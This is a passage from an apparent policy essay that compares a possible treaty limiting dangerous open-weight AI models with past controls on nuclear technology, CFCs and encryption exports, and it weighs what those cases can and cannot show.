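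In May 1999, an appeals court upheld the district judge's decision in Bernstein's lawsuit, but it withdrew its opinion so that more judges could hear the case. The government relaxed the rules before the rehearing. The lawsuit put pressure on the government, but it ended without a final appellate ruling on whether the Constitution protects code, let alone model weights.

Companies pressed for looser export controls because they had to sell foreign customers weaker encryption than their competitors could offer. Online shopping made the problem worse because buyers had to send card numbers securely. FindLaw's *Controls on Export of Encryption Source Code in Jeopardy* (1999) called encryption one of the most sensitive areas in electronic commerce. By then the controls were costing American companies sales without keeping strong encryption from foreigners who wanted it.

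In January 2000 the Commerce Department let companies export mass-market encryption of any strength to most customers after a single technical review. Anyone could post free encryption source code online without a review, as long as they told the government where to find it. Notice, the lightest of the six release obligations considered for AI models, was the only one that still applied to published code.

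International rules had never covered published code. The Wassenaar Arrangement, founded in 1996, is an informal group of states that coordinate export controls on weapons and technology with military uses. Its control list excluded software "in the public domain", which people could pass on without restriction. In 1998 its members tightened controls on mass-market encryption with keys longer than 64 bits but kept this exemption. A German company might therefore need a licence to export encryption software that a German programmer could give away online. A treaty on open weights would have to remove the exemption for dangerous models.

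### How open weights compare

The table compares these cases with an open-weight model dangerous enough to fall under a capability threshold.

| | Civil nuclear technology | CFCs | Encryption | Dangerous open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can anyone recall copies? | Inspectors can track equipment and material, but knowledge stays | Not once the gas escapes, but it can't be copied | No | No |
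| Does supply pass through few hands? | Yes, seven states at first | Yes, fewer than half a dozen major producers | No, a student could write a program | Yes before release, no afterwards |
| Is there a substitute? | Reactors with imported fuel instead of enrichment plants | Yes, at a higher price | Weaker products, which customers disliked | Weaker open models or access to closed ones |
| Was harm visible before the limit? | Yes | Partly | Little that the public could see | Some cyberattacks, but no catastrophe |

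Once published, open weights are most like encryption. Downloaded copies keep working even if the developer closes down, whereas a CFC producer's customers lost their future supply when it stopped production. A release limit imposed after publication would probably fail for the same reason the encryption controls did.

Far fewer developers can train the strongest AI models than can write encryption software. Bernstein wrote the encryption program Snuffle as a graduate student, whereas Mistral used thousands of advanced processors to train Large 4. Before a model is published, governments can therefore identify the few companies able to train one, as they could identify the makers of reactors and CFCs. This becomes harder as training gets cheaper.

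The available substitutes for open weights are worse than those for CFCs. A refrigerator with a different coolant still keeps food cold, but a government that can't download a strong open model must use a weaker one or depend on a closed one.

It also matters who profits from the substitute. DuPont made the chemical that the treaty restricted and could sell the replacement to the same customers. Maxwell and Briscoe describe alliances between environmentalists and such companies as coalitions of "the green and the greedy". Alibaba and Mistral, which already sell some closed models, could be in a similar position. If a limit kept every developer's strongest models closed, they might earn more by selling access to their own.

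The ozone case is encouraging for supporters of an early limit, because governments acted on an alarming observation and a plausible theory without waiting for visible harm. Scientists had reported the hole over Antarctica in 1985, but they had not proved its cause when governments signed the Montreal Protocol. Benedick told the Senate that most scientists thought the hole was an anomaly, and measurements showed no increase in ultraviolet light at ground level. The nuclear suppliers, by contrast, acted only after India had used their exports to make a bomb.

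In late 2026, the evidence that open-weight models were dangerous went beyond theory, but no such model had caused a catastrophe. Hackers had used DeepSeek's model against organisations in several countries, and models could complete simulated attacks. A government could reasonably compare this evidence with the ozone hole. Another could reply that officials had also warned about encryption, and that its spread mostly made people safer.

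### The limits of three chosen cases

The nuclear suppliers' guidelines show that a state can accept a limit on something it promotes, but one example doesn't show how often states do. People remember these three cases because something important happened in them, while many proposed limits failed before they attracted much attention. Even in a random sample, two successes out of three would be statistically consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 9 to 99 percent.

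The cases also do not isolate a single cause. In the eighteen months before the Montreal Protocol, DuPont changed its position, public alarm about the ozone hole grew, and American producers faced the threat of domestic regulation. If any one of these had been missing, the treaty might have been much weaker or never signed. The historians agree on most of the events but disagree about which mattered most.

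Encryption is also an imperfect test of a treaty on open weights. American controls failed while people in other countries could freely publish equivalent software. The Wassenaar members never tried to restrict public-domain code together, so their experience can't show whether a joint limit on publication would have held.
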